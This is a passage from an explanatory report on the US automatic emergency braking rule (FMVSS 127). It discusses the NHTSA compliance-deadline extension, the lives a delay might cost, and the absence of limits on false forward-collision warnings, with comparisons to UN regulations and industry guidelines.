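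Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, argues that carmakers already had more than five years to comply and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. It also opposes weakening any of the rule's other provisions. The National Consumers League (2026) criticised the proposed delay too.

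The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a car can have AEB and still fall far short of the standard. Delaying the rule could also lead to many deaths and injuries. The Federal Register document estimates that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year. If this estimate is for a year when every car on the road complies, each year's new cars would save about 362 lives over their time on the road. A two-year delay would then lead to about 700 more deaths, spread over many years. The number would be lower if many cars met the standard before the deadline.

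NHTSA would have to weigh those losses against the harm from any extra false braking that the earlier deadline would cause. Nobody seems to have measured that harm, and it can't be estimated from complaint counts alone. NHTSA would also need to know the number of false activations per mile, how hard and how long the cars braked, and how often another vehicle hit them.

### Limits on false warnings

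FMVSS 127 sets no limit on false warnings. Its two false-activation tests measure only braking, so a car could sound an alarm at every steel plate and still pass. The rule may also make each false alarm more annoying, because the car must suppress other audio, such as music, while the warning sounds. The ban on an off switch may apply to warnings too, since the Federal Register document generally treats FCW as part of AEB. If so, owners would lose an option that 17% of Equinox drivers used.

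UN Regulation No. 152 requires systems to minimise false warnings and avoid false braking, but it sets no maximum number of either. An approval authority therefore has more freedom than under the US rule to question a system that passes its track tests but irritates drivers, although the manufacturer can dispute what "minimise" means.

The UN's 2013 rule for lorries and buses, Regulation No. 131, included a pass-or-fail test for false warnings. The vehicle had to drive between two parked cars at 50 km/h without braking or issuing a warning. This was stricter than the equivalent US test because a warning alone meant failure, but it covered only one situation.

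The voluntary US commitment had requirements for the timing of warnings but, as IIHS describes it, no limit on their number. The J2400 guideline recommends less than one nuisance alert a week but does not require it. To turn this into a rule, a regulator would have to define a nuisance alert so that a car or a tester could apply the definition consistently, and then count these alerts over thousands of miles of ordinary driving. Without a requirement to detect real threats, a carmaker could meet the limit by making its system less sensitive.
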